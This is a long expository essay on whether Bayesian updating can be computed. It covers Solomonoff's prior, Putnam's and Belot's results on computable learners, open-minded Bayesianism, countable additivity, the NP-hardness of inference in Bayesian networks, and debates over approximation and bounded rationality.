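Another of Solomonoff's ideas, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, keeps the faulty programs in. A universal machine, which can run any program, reads an endless string of random bits from a fair coin. The prior probability of some data is the chance that the machine's output begins with those data. If a 20-bit program prints the all-black sequence, the chance that the input begins with that program is 2^−20, about one in a million. The all-black sequence therefore has a prior of at least 2^−20, and sequences with shorter programs have a higher guaranteed minimum.

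The prior's probability for a run of symbols is the product of the probabilities it gives to each actual symbol in turn. For this sequence, that product never falls below 2^−20. Each time the prior gives the actual next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 times, however long the sequence goes on. The same reasoning works for every computable sequence, with the length of a program for it in place of 20.

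Some of the faulty programs print a few symbols and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next symbol can add up to less than 1. No program can calculate the prior exactly, either. A program can only approximate it from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with the data. The estimates never decrease, but nobody can tell how far below the true value they are.

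The prior's predictions are even harder to compute than the prior itself. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the prior of the data followed by a 1, divided by the prior of the data alone. As the estimates of both numbers rise, their ratio can go up or down. The predictions are limit computable, but Sterkenburg proves, with a construction close to Putnam's original one, that no program can approximate them even from below. Suppose one could. We write 1s until the program shows that the probability of another 1 is above 1/2, which must happen because the prior learns the sequence of all 1s. Then we write a 0, go back to writing 1s until the program again shows a probability above 1/2, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, so the prior should learn it. But the prior makes a 1 more likely just before every 0, so it never learns the sequence.

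### Does Solomonoff's prior answer Putnam?

It meets Putnam's first demand by giving up the second. Sterkenburg asks whether a weaker version of the second demand would be reasonable, and his answer depends on what "universal" means.

Allowing for every pattern could mean that the prior learns whatever pattern the world contains. This requires another substantial assumption about nature, that the world's patterns are computable. Someone who makes that assumption and no longer cares whether her method is computable could use the mixture of computable hypotheses, which has no missing probability.

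The other reading looks more promising. Perhaps nature isn't computable, but the methods people can follow are, and a universal method would be one that does about as well as any of them on any data. (Hans Reichenbach defended induction similarly, arguing that it succeeds if any method does.) Solomonoff's prior does about as well as every computable method, in the sense that its product of probabilities is never smaller than theirs by more than a fixed factor, but it isn't computable itself. To include it, we would have to count every limit computable method as something people can follow, and it doesn't do about as well as all of those. Putnam's construction works on limit computable methods too, and yields a limit computable sequence that defeats any given one of them. Sterkenburg shows that the same thing happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputability, and concludes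 that Putnam was right.

Treating the prior as an ideal to approximate, as its defenders often suggest, does not give a computable method that succeeds on every computable sequence. Anyone who uses an approximation has to decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable, so it fails on some computable sequence. If no program could make it, the procedure isn't computable. There are also infinitely many universal machines, each with its own version of the prior, and the probabilities that two versions give to the same finite data can differ by any factor. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior doesn't rule out any computable method.

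He also doubts that the theory justifies a preference for simplicity. The guarantee holds as long as every computable hypothesis has a positive weight, whether or not shorter programs get more. The weights do affect how soon the prior's predictions become accurate for a given sequence, but that speed depends on which programs are short, which in turn depends on the choice of machine.

Even where it works, Solomonoff's prior can treat a black raven as evidence against "all ravens are black". This couldn't happen while the data consisted only of ravens, because the law then entailed that the next observation would be of something black. Once the data include other objects, such as shoes, the law no longer entails that the next object is a black raven.

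Suppose someone gives credence 0.6 to seeing white shoes for ever, 0.1 to seeing black ravens for ever, and 0.3 to seeing one black raven followed by white ravens for ever. The law that all ravens are black is true under the first two hypotheses (under the first because there are no ravens to violate it), so her credence in it is 0.7. If the first object she sees is a black raven, this rules out the first hypothesis, and her credence in the law falls to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

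Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that Solomonoff's prior sometimes behaves like this. If the data follow a computable sequence in which every raven is black, credence in the law drops infinitely often under the prior as defined above. If we rescale the prior so that the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to 1, credence drops only finitely often. Leike and Hutter keep the prior and reject the principle that a black raven always supports the law, and the example with the shoes suggests that they are right. Credence in the law still tends to 1 despite the drops, because the actual sequence has a positive weight of its own.

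### What can a computable learner learn?

Putnam's argument shows that a computable prior must miss some pattern, but not how much it misses. *Mechanical Turkeys* studies this question for learners who know that their data are computable. Belot defines an extrapolator as a program that takes the symbols so far and either guesses the next one, 0 or 1, or runs forever without answering. An extrapolator learns a sequence if it guesses wrong or fails to answer only finitely many times, and weakly learns it if the proportion of such failures tends to 0.

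A learner with no limits on computation can always succeed with a simple strategy. It lists all the possible sequences, perhaps with the simplest first, and predicts the next symbol from the first sequence that fits the data. The data eventually rule out every false sequence listed before the true one. Belot calls this learning by enumeration. A computable learner would need a program to produce the list, but no program can list all the computable sequences.

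This restriction matters because some computable learners succeed where no computable learner by enumeration can. Number all the programs, and call a sequence self-describing if it starts with k zeros and then a 1, where k is the number of a program that prints the whole sequence. A simple extrapolator learns all of these sequences. It guesses 0 until it sees a 1, counts the zeros, and then runs the program with that number to predict the rest. Its only mistake is on the first 1.

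No extrapolator that always gives an answer can learn every self-describing sequence. Given any such extrapolator, we can form, for each k, a sequence that starts with k zeros and a 1, and in which every later digit is the opposite of the extrapolator's guess. The recursion theorem, a classical result about programs, implies that for some k, program number k prints the sequence formed from k. That sequence is self-describing, and the extrapolator guesses every digit after the first 1 wrong. A learner by enumeration learns only the sequences on its list, and Belot shows that for any list a program can produce, some extrapolator that always answers learns everything on it, so learning by enumeration fails too.

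Belot has an example that isn't a trick with program numbers, although these sequences may look like one. Karlis Podnieks proved in 1974 that no extrapolator learns every computable sequence, and in 1975 that one extrapolator weakly learns them all. After n symbols, Podnieks's extrapolator considers only programs whose numbers are at most log₂ n, and looks for one that reproduces the data and gives a next symbol. It never reuses a program that has led it to a wrong guess. If program number 10 prints the sequence, the extrapolator may fail to answer during the first 1,024 symbols, but it makes only about 20 wrong guesses in the first million. Any learner by enumeration does worse on some computable sequences, where its proportion of failures does not settle below one half.

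### What a Bayesian pays to keep up

Bayesians do better than learners by enumeration, at least in theory. Belot proves that for every extrapolator there is a computable prior that assigns 0 a probability above 1/2 whenever the extrapolator guesses 0, below 1/2 whenever it guesses 1, and exactly 1/2 if it never answers.

No program can tell in general whether the extrapolator will produce an output, but Belot keeps the prior computable by making its lean smaller the longer the output takes. Suppose the extrapolator is given 1, 0, 1 and outputs 0 after three steps of computation. The prior then gives 0 a probability of 1/2 + 1/10⁴, or 0.5001. If the output had taken a thousand steps, the probability would have been 1/2 + 1/10¹⁰⁰¹. To calculate the probability to six decimal places, we only have to run the extrapolator for about six steps, because a later output would make too small a difference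 to matter.

Applied to Podnieks's extrapolator, the construction gives a computable prior that, on every computable sequence, assigns the actual next term a probability above 1/2 almost all the time. Putnam's argument doesn't exclude such a prior. To build a sequence that always goes against it, we would have to know which next term it makes more probable, and no finite calculation can distinguish a probability of exactly 1/2 from one that differs by too little to detect. Rounding to within 0.05 doesn't help, because all the prior's probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51.

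Belot proves that a computable prior's probabilities for the correct next symbol can tend to 1 on every sequence in a class only if some extrapolator that always makes a prediction learns the whole class. The proof builds such an extrapolator from the prior, using a threshold, say near 0.7, that the prior's probability of 0 never equals exactly (Belot shows that there always is one). The extrapolator predicts 0 when the probability is above the threshold and 1 when it is below. A close enough approximation of the probability always settles which side it is on, so the extrapolator always makes a prediction. If the prior's probabilities for the correct next symbol tended to 1 on every self-describing sequence, the extrapolator would learn all of those sequences, which is impossible. So if a Bayesian with a computable prior keeps giving the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2 on all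 those sequences, that probability must come back arbitrarily close to 1/2, again and again, on some of them.

The problem is worse for universal statements. Belot's construction never gives the next symbol a probability above 0.51, so the probability of any run of n symbols is at most 0.51ⁿ, which tends to 0. The prior therefore gives probability 0 to "all ravens are black" and to every other law that fixes the whole sequence. This believer may think each raven is more likely than not to be black while being certain that the law is false. Laplace's believer was also certain that the law is false, but she at least became confident that the next raven would be black.

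Such a believer also can't make full use of her knowledge that the data are computable. She would like to give probability 1 to the set of computable sequences, but Belot proves that no computable prior that does so can favor the correct next term, with only finitely many exceptions, on every self-describing sequence. To match the simple extrapolator that counts zeros, she has to give some credence to the set of uncomputable sequences, even though she knows that none of them can occur.

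### Adding hypotheses later

Putnam thought that his argument doesn't apply to scientists because they don't start with a complete list of hypotheses. Instead, people propose hypotheses over time, and scientists accept the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true computable law, scientists using this method will eventually accept it and keep it.

Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, replies that this comparison is unfair to Bayesians. Putnam's method succeeds on every computable sequence only if people eventually propose every computable law, and no program could generate such a stream of proposals. With the proposals included, the method is no more computable than Solomonoff's prior. If the method may use hypotheses from outside, Bayesians may too.

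Standard Bayesian theory has no way to add a hypothesis later, since one missing from the prior stays at credence 0. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn have proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism that allows such additions. In one version, the believer sets aside an unspecified share of her prior for a catch-all hypothesis, which stands for everything nobody has thought of yet. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, she moves some of the catch-all's prior to it and works out its posterior as if it had been there from the start. In another version, she says nothing about the catch-all, chooses a posterior for the new hypothesis directly and scales down the others to make room.

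Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, show that these proposals lose the guarantee that made the standard theory attractive. Even if the true hypothesis is on the believer's list, her predictions may never converge to the true probabilities, because there can be an endless supply of false hypotheses tailored to fit the data already seen.

Suppose a woman watches repeated tosses of a fair coin. She gives "the coin is fair" a prior of 1/2 and the catch-all the other half. After each tail, a friend proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly the results seen so far and will land heads from now on. She gives a proposal made after t tosses a prior of 1/(2t(t + 1)), taken from the catch-all, so the proposals never use the catch-all up. If the 20th toss is a tail, the new proposal gets a prior of 1/840. But it gives the 20 results probability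 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them 2^−20, so the proposal is now favoured over the fair-coin hypothesis by about 2,500 to 1, and she is almost certain that the next toss will be heads. The next tail refutes the proposal, but her friend then makes a new one. She goes on expecting heads for ever, even though the true hypothesis was on her list from the start.

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose that old data should not count in favour of a new hypothesis. Their "forward-looking" believer treats each new hypothesis as if it had assigned the past data the same probability she did, and she limits how much prior probability new hypotheses can receive. If the friend makes his first proposal after 20 tosses, the odds are 420 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that her predictions converge to the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is on her list.

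Under this strict rule, a scientist who finds a simple law that explains centuries of old observations would get no credit for it until new observations came in. The rule also leaves open who would think of the true hypothesis, a question that Sterkenburg and de Heide deliberately set aside. Open-minded Bayesianism thus lets a computable believer benefit from discoveries but doesn't guarantee that anyone will make them.

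### Computability and countable additivity

Computability may also limit which axioms a believer can adopt. Some Bayesians, including de Finetti and Elga, do without countable additivity. Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that no real reasoner can follow them. He offers a proof that a computable probability measure on a countably generated algebra (a family of events built from a countable set of events) must be countably additive.

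His example is de Finetti's lottery, in which every whole number is equally likely to win. Each finite set of numbers then has probability 0, and the set of all numbers has probability 1. Suppose a program could calculate the probability of any set from an endless list of facts about whether each number is in the set. For the set of all numbers, we give it the facts "1 is in", "2 is in", "3 is in" and so on. It must eventually give an estimate close to 1, after reading only finitely many facts, say those about the first m numbers. But the same facts are true of the set that contains only those m numbers. The program would give that set the same estimate, which would be wrong because the set has probability 0.

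More memory or speed would not help, because the program has to answer after reading a finite part of an infinite list. Lopez-Wild concludes that a person's coherent, computable credences must be countably additive. He adds that nobody can have a duty to do what no computable reasoner can do, so mere finite additivity can't be a norm for reasoners like us.

The argument depends on how the program receives the sets. The difficulty can disappear if the program gets a finite description instead of an endless list. An example is the woman who gave credence 1/2 to "all ravens are black" and 1/2 to there being exactly one exception, with probability 0 for each place where the exception might be. If she has credences only in the law, in statements about particular ravens, and in combinations of these using "and", "or" and "not", a short program can calculate all of them. It treats every raven that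 a statement mentions as black, evaluates the statement once with the law true and once with the law false, and adds 1/2 each time the statement is true. Her credences are computable, but they are not countably additive, because the possible places for the exception have probability 0 each and 1/2 together.

So a Bayesian who rejects countable additivity can still have computable credences if she limits herself to statements like these. She faces Lopez-Wild's problem if, like de Finetti, she wants a probability for every set of places where the exception might be, including sets that have no finite description.

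## Does it count against Bayesianism that updating is too hard to compute?

A believer who asks only finitely many yes-or-no questions can always calculate her credences in principle, but the calculation may take longer than her lifetime. There are 2^n ways to answer n yes-or-no questions, and a prior has to give each of them a probability (Mukund 2023, *Lecture 21*). One of these probabilities follows from the rest, because they add up to 1. Thirty questions need more than a billion numbers. The 300 switches of the lamp described earlier need about 2 × 10^90, and conditionalising on the position of one switch would mean adding up half of them.

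If the variables were all independent, n numbers would be enough. But someone who treats them all as independent can't learn about one from another, which was the problem with Popper's argument about ravens.

A Bayesian network is a compromise between these extremes. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow into each node from every variable it directly depends on (its parents). Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. To get the probability of a complete description of the world, we multiply one entry from each table. If flu causes fever, and fever causes absence from work, then

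p(flu, fever, absent) = p(flu) × p(fever | flu) × p(absent | fever)

Bayesian networks can make it practical to specify a prior over hundreds of variables. For example, a chain of 300 binary variables, each depending directly only on the one before, needs 1 + 2 × 299 = 599 probabilities. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact conditional probabilities from Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general.

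A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Almost all computer scientists expect that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

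### Turning a formula into a network

The proof works, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, because a network can encode any formula of propositional logic. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or C)

We make A, B and C nodes without parents and give each the probabilities of a fair coin. Each bracket becomes a node whose parents are the letters in it. Its table contains only 1s and 0s: the node is true with probability 1 if the letters' values make the bracket true, and with probability 0 if they don't. Further nodes join the brackets with "and", two at a time, until a single output node remains. (Joining a hundred brackets in one step would require a table with 2^100 rows.)

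The three coins can land in eight ways. The output is true in the three where C is heads and at least one of A and B is heads, so its probability is 3/8. If we add a fourth bracket, (not C), no outcome makes the output true, so its probability drops to 0. In general, the output has positive probability exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula.

Deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, SAT, the first problem proved to be among the hardest in NP. The network is not much longer than the formula, so a fast method for exact inference would also solve SAT quickly. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, use a similar construction for problems whose variables can have more than two values.

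"No assignment satisfies this formula" is a universal statement over a finite domain. The lamp is an example. Its wiring can be written as a formula, and "every setting of the switches leaves the lamp lit" means that no setting satisfies "the lamp is dark". None of the earlier difficulties about infinite domains, unnamed ravens or unintended models arises here, yet we may never find out whether the statement is true. A single dark setting would refute it, but nobody knows whether true statements of this kind always have short proofs.

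### What the hardness results cover

Cooper's theorem is about exact probabilities. The output's probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, so calculating it exactly amounts to counting them, which seems to be much harder than finding out whether there are any. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proves that counting is intractable even for some formulas that are trivial to satisfy. For example, a monotone formula, such as (A or B) and (B or C), contains no "not", so making every letter true always satisfies it. Five of the eight assignments satisfy this one, but no fast method is known for counting them in longer formulas. Roth also finds that counting is hard for rules of the form "if A and B, then C", even though deduction with them is fast. For most of these restricted classes, he shows that even estimating the count is intractable.

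Asking only whether a probability is above some threshold doesn't make the computation easy. Kwisthout and de Campos (2015), in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, report that this question is complete for the complexity class PP, even if every node with parents is a plain "or" of those parents. A typical problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

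Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities in networks is also NP-hard. Huggins distinguishes two senses of "approximate". A relative approximation is within some factor of the true value, for example between half and double. If the true value is 0, the estimate must also be 0, so Cooper's argument carries over directly. An absolute approximation is within some fixed distance of the true value, such as 0.01, and its hardness is less obvious. Absolute approximation is easy when there is no evidence to condition on, because if you toss the coins 10,000 times, the fraction of runs in which the output is true will usually be within 0.01 of the right answer.

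Evidence makes the computation hard. For example, suppose the lamp is connected to a bell, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she sets the 300 switches at random, and the bell rings if the lamp is dark. If it lands tails, she tosses 310 more coins, and the bell rings if they all land heads. The problem is to find the probability that the first coin landed heads, given that the bell rings.

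If every setting leaves the lamp lit, the probability of heads is 0. If at least one setting makes it dark, the bell had a chance of ringing of at least 2^−300 after heads and only 2^−310 after tails. The odds in favour of heads are at least 1,024 to 1, so the probability of heads is above 0.999. Anyone who could estimate this probability to within 0.49 would therefore know whether the universal statement about the lamp is true.

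However, if only a handful of settings make the lamp dark, the chance of ever hearing the bell is below 10^−88. If a sizeable share of them do, the bell rings often and a simulation would soon show that they do. This bell is therefore not a practical problem. But the general problem remains, because a believer's total evidence is nearly always improbable. If a patient's file records 50 findings and each could easily have gone either way, the chance of that exact file is about 2^−50, or one in a quadrillion.

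Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved in 2011 that conditionalising is sometimes impossible for any program, however long it runs. They constructed two quantities whose joint distribution a program can compute, although no program can compute the distribution of one given the exact value of the other. Such a program would solve Turing's halting problem. Unlike the theorems about networks, this one doesn't rest on an unproved assumption about which problems are hard. But the evidence is a real number known to infinitely many decimal places, which had probability 0 beforehand. If the evidence is a finite report with a positive probability, the posterior is the ratio of two computable numbers and is itself computable. Ackerman, Freer and Roy also showed that computability returns if the measurement includes random error of a suitably smooth kind. Real measurements include error,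 so I think their theorem matters less for scientists than Cooper's does.

All the hardness results for networks concern the worst case. Kwisthout and de Campos stress that an NP-hardness proof rules out only a fast method that works on every instance. Most of the problems people meet in practice could still be easy.

### Is the world easy enough?

One reply to the charge of intractability is that real problems have structure. The most important kind, since work by Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter in 1988, is low treewidth. Treewidth is roughly the number of variables a calculation has to track together as it moves through the network. A chain has treewidth 1, because once we know one link, knowing the earlier links doesn't help us predict the later ones. For yes-or-no variables, the standard algorithm takes on the order of 2^t × n steps, where t is the treewidth and n the number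 of variables. With 300 variables, a treewidth of 20 requires about 300 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds, while a treewidth of 100 requires about 4 × 10^32.

This explains why every posterior about ravens so far took only a line of arithmetic. Given the law, or given a fixed chance of being black, the colours of different ravens are independent. The network is a star with one hypothesis in the middle and an arrow to each raven, and its treewidth is 1 however many ravens there are. Confirming a simple law from its instances is about as easy as Bayesian inference gets. Inference becomes hard when many hypotheses interact, as when each symptom has several possible causes and each cause has several symptoms.

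No general algorithm is likely to avoid the dependence on treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues prove that no algorithm can perform inference on arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails. (This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is that solving a standard version of SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.) They allow that a special algorithm might exploit some other feature of a particular class of networks. But *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes treewidth as a determining factor in how much computation exact methods require.

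Structure in a network's probabilities, as well as in its diagram, can make updating faster. Huggins reports that Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised method in 1997 for networks without extreme conditional probabilities. In these networks, changing the values of a node's parents never multiplies the probability of any of the node's values by too large a factor. The lamp's wiring violates this condition because its probability tables contain only 1s and 0s, and Huggins concludes that this kind of determinism is the obstacle to fast updating.

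That is a problem for universal statements, because a strict law such as "all ravens are black" is deterministic by definition. Softening it to "ravens are black with probability 0.999" would replace it with a different hypothesis. Mild probabilities can also combine into extreme ones. If each of 300 observations favours one hypothesis by 2 to 1, and they are independent given each hypothesis, together they favour it by 2^300 to 1. So a guarantee for mild networks can't extend to unlimited amounts of evidence.

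A believer also can't choose how complicated the dependencies in the world are. If she deletes arrows from her network to reduce its treewidth, she can calculate quickly and correctly, but from a prior that isn't hers. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, offer a reason to expect people's networks to have low treewidth anyway. Programs that learn networks from data do better with a limit on treewidth, because the limit keeps them from fitting accidents in the data, and people probably avoid such overfitting too. This is a plausible guess about psychology, but it doesn't show that a person's evidence supports the simplified network.

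### Is a good approximation enough?

Statisticians rarely calculate posteriors exactly. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, lists Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) among the classic alternatives. An MCMC program starts from a complete description of the world that fits the evidence and repeatedly tries a small change to it. It accepts or rejects each change according to the ratio of the two descriptions' probabilities, so it never has to compute p(e), which would require an enormous sum. If the small changes can lead from any description that fits the evidence to any other, then in the long run the program spends time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability.

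*Computing Bayes* (2022) separates methods like this, whose error shrinks as they run, from methods that only aim at an approximation of the posterior. For simulation methods of the first kind, the error typically falls with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. But people may not know how long the program must run to be accurate. If two very different explanations both fit the evidence and everything between them is improbable, the program can stay near one of them for longer than anyone is prepared to wait. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, point out that people often stop MCMC well before theory guarantees accuracy. They consider estimates without error bounds inappropriate for some uses, such as diagnosing a deadly disease when the treatment is also risky.

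Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij's *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* is the most direct attack on the appeal to approximation. It is a letter to cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian. These modellers often admit that exact inference is intractable but say that the brain approximates it. The letter's example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the combination of hypotheses with the highest probability given the evidence. This is a different task from calculating one posterior, but it is hard for similar reasons. It is NP-hard to find that combination, to find one whose probability is close to the highest, or even to find one whose probability exceeds a fixed number q, for every q between 0 and 1.

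Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate algorithms often work well. They argue that such an algorithm is both fast and accurate only on some inputs, and that the problem was already tractable for those inputs. We still need to explain which inputs these are.

Kwisthout and van Rooij consider how to find the explanation that is most probable in the largest number of possible worlds, where a world settles every variable that we neither observe nor want to explain. One shortcut is to sample some worlds at random, find the best explanation in each and take a majority vote. Suppose there are two rival explanations. If one is more probable in 90 per cent of worlds, five samples identify it correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. If it is more probable in 51 per cent, the same reliability takes about 13,500 samples. If its lead is only 2^−100, it takes around 10^60. Sampling therefore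 works well when most worlds agree and treewidth is low, but it is impractical when the worlds are almost evenly split.

A near tie between two explanations often hardly matters, since neither then has much of an advantage. This fits an older warning against reading too much into the theorems. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999), Jaakkola and Jordan insisted that the two NP-hardness proofs don't make exact and approximate inference "equally hard". They noted that engineers can't solve most problems in fluid mechanics exactly, but that approximate techniques work well across large areas of the subject. They expected the same of probabilistic inference, with different techniques for different classes of problem.

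Both sides can be right, because approximation lets a believer handle more problems, but not all of them. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi make this more precise by asking which approximations a good SAT solver makes easier. These programs have improved enormously and now handle many large formulas, although no one can guarantee that they will handle the next one. With a solver, a randomised method can estimate the number of satisfying assignments to within a chosen factor. It adds random conditions to the formula, each met by about half of all assignments, and uses the solver to check whether any satisfying assignments remain. If they run out after about 40 conditions, there were roughly 2^40 of them. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a solver provably gives no comparable help to someone who insists on certainty instead of a high probability of success, or on a small absolute error in the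 count.

### When the believer has to act

Requiring only good decisions of a believer, rather than accurate credences, helps less than one would hope, according to Liu's *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026). In the paper's set-up, the possible states of the world, the available actions and their payoffs are few and fixed. The decision maker receives a signal and a full description of the process that produced it, but no table of likelihoods. She is like an investor who understands how a firm's accounts are produced and has to interpret this year's.

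Assuming that PP contains problems with no fast solution, Liu proves that always choosing the best action is intractable unless one action is best in every state. His reduction resembles the lamp and the bell. The signal's meaning depends on how many assignments satisfy a formula, and the posterior can be so close to the threshold between two actions that a tiny difference in the count determines which is better.

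Accepting a nearly best action doesn't make the problem tractable if the guarantee has to hold after every signal. Suppose a doctor's treatment is worth 10 if the patient is ill and 6 if not, while waiting is worth 2 if the patient is ill and 10 if not. A doctor who treats everyone without reading any test gets at least 60 per cent of the best available payoff, whether or not the patient is ill. Liu's theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even 61 per cent after every possible result of every possible test. This remains true for tests with only two possible results.

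Matters improve if she cares about her average payoff over all the results she might get. When a test has few possible results, she can simulate it many times for ill and for healthy patients, record how often each result comes up and choose accordingly. Liu shows that this comes as close to the best average as she likes, short of perfection, with any confidence short of certainty. The simulations may miss a result that almost never occurs, but such a result hardly affects the average. So for tests like these, the hardness lies entirely in rare signals like the bell. When the number of possible results grows exponentially, as with a detailed scan, the hardness returns even for averages, and no fast method improves on ignoring the test for every way of producing the signals. (This again depends on an unproved but standard assumption.)

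These theorems are also about the worst case, in which a scanner's output encodes a logic puzzle. Real scanners don't work that way, and doctors do better with scans than without them. But they do so by relying on regularities that some scans have, which Bayes's theorem doesn't specify.

### A law or a tool?

Many Bayesians think the difficulty of computing updates doesn't count against their view, because they proposed conditionalisation as a standard for judging beliefs rather than as a procedure. A standard can be correct even if nobody can meet it.

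Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the founder of the web forum LessWrong, defended this view in a 2018 essay that contrasts "toolbox-thinking" with "law-thinking". He was partly answering Chapman, who regards Bayesian methods as one tool among many and a fairly small part of what effective thinking needs. Yudkowsky's example of a law is the triangle inequality, by which going straight from A to C is never longer than going through B. Someone lost in a maze may be unable to use this fact, and someone pushing a wheelchair may take a longer route to avoid stairs, but the inequality still holds. He thinks the probability axioms likewise determine which conclusions the evidence supports, whether or not any usable algorithm reaches them.

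A Bayesian can call a belief mistaken without blaming the person who holds it for failing to do a calculation that people can't carry out. Chess players make a similar distinction. A move can be a mistake because it throws away a win sixty moves deep, but nobody blames the player if no human could have seen it. Lopez-Wild argued that people can't have a duty to do what no computable reasoner could do. A Bayesian can agree, because calling a belief mistaken doesn't imply that anyone had a duty to avoid it.

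But Chapman has a point that the maze example obscures. People can compare two routes by measuring them, without knowing the shortest one, but they generally can't compare two credences this way. If one woman gives credence 0.3 to "every setting leaves the lamp lit" and another gives 0.6, one of them is closer to the correct value by the standard, but nobody can find out which without solving the problem. The standard therefore can't guide anyone through the hard cases or help a critic judge them. People facing such cases need rules of thumb, and those rules must be justified by something other than agreement with a posterior that nobody has calculated.

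Sometimes a forecaster who can't do the full Bayesian calculation can still do part of it. In *The Bounded Bayesian*, a paper from the early 1990s, Laskey considers a forecaster who has too many statistical models to use all at once. She uses one at a time, and in each period she picks another to compare with it. She multiplies each of the two models' priors by the probability that model gave to the data so far, and keeps the model with the higher product. This requires two numbers instead of a sum over all the models. Laskey proves that if the forecaster tries every model infinitely often, her forecasts will, with a probability that tends to 1, come arbitrarily close to those of the full Bayesian mixture, which she could never compute. The Bayesian ideal is useful here because it supplies both the rule for comparing models and the target that the forecasts approach.

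The guarantee again holds only in the long run, and Laskey admits that real forecasters cannot wait that long. With 2^300 models, the right one might not come up before the sun burns out. The forecaster also has to keep all her old data to test each new model on them. Laskey considers a version in which the forecaster forgets old data, but it also requires that models which fit well now fitted well in the past.

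### The cost of thinking

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard of rationality that accounts for the limits on computation. He distinguished a first type of rationality, which maximises expected utility and ignores the time and effort of calculating, from a second type, which takes them into account. Suppose someone offers a woman $10 for correctly saying whether the lamp stays lit in every setting. Under the first type she ought to know the answer, whereas under the second she ought to try a few thousand settings, run a SAT solver for a minute and then guess.

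This is surely better advice, but working out how long to think is another decision under uncertainty. It also takes time and effort, and it may be harder than the original problem. If she must optimise that decision too, she faces a regress. She has to stop somewhere and follow a habit she hasn't justified by calculation. Good's proposal explains why a person may reasonably fall short of the Bayesian ideal, but it doesn't specify what her credences should be when she does.

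In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy makes a related point against cognitive scientists who defend human rationality by saying that the mind approximates a Bayesian one. He thinks this defence is "simply mistaken" on any reasonable understanding of "approximation". He allows that it may be a sensible research method to say instead that the brain is rational given its limited resources.

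### Does it pay to come closer?

Neyman assumes that a reasonably accurate belief is worth having even when a perfectly accurate one is unattainable. Julia Staffel defends a similar idea about coherence in her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*. She argues that people gain something by becoming less incoherent, even if they can never be fully coherent.

Suppose a man gives credence 0.6 to heads and 0.6 to tails on the same toss. If he buys a $1 ticket on each at the price he considers fair, he spends $1.20 and gets back $1 however the coin lands. Lowering both credences to 0.55 halves his sure loss and also makes him more accurate. If we measure inaccuracy by adding the squares of the distances from the truth, his score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 at the start, 0.505 after the change and 0.5 once he reaches 0.5 for each. These scores are the same whether the coin lands heads or tails. More generally,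 on this measure, moving incoherent credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones improves accuracy in every possible world.

The straight line is essential. If the man lowers only his credence in heads, from 0.6 to 0.4, he becomes perfectly coherent. But his inaccuracy rises from 0.52 to 0.72 if the coin lands heads. In hard cases, nobody can find the line. A woman with credence 0.5 that the lamp stays lit in every setting should move to 1 if it does and to 0 if it doesn't. Staffel's result guarantees an improvement if she moves the right way, but she would have to solve the problem to know which way that is.

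Closeness is also ambiguous. Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish explanations that are nearly as probable as the best one from explanations that resemble it. Suppose the best explanation of a patient's symptoms is flu with dehydration, at 0.30, and the next is appendicitis alone, at 0.29. Appendicitis is an excellent approximation in probability, but it calls for surgery instead of rest and water. Flu without dehydration resembles the best explanation much more closely, but its probability might be 0.02.

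Economists have long known that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others can make things worse. The same can be true of beliefs. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 100, and a positive result on either of two tests favours the disease by 10 to 1. The laboratory runs both tests on the same sample, which may be contaminated, so the second result always agrees with the first and adds nothing. After two positive results, the correct odds are 1/99 × 10, or a probability of about 0.09. A doctor who can't track how all her tests depend on one another treats them as independent, as bounded reasoners often must, and multiplies the odds by 100. She also wrongly believes that the disease affects only 1 patient in 1,000. Her two mistakes nearly cancel, so her posterior is also about 0.09.

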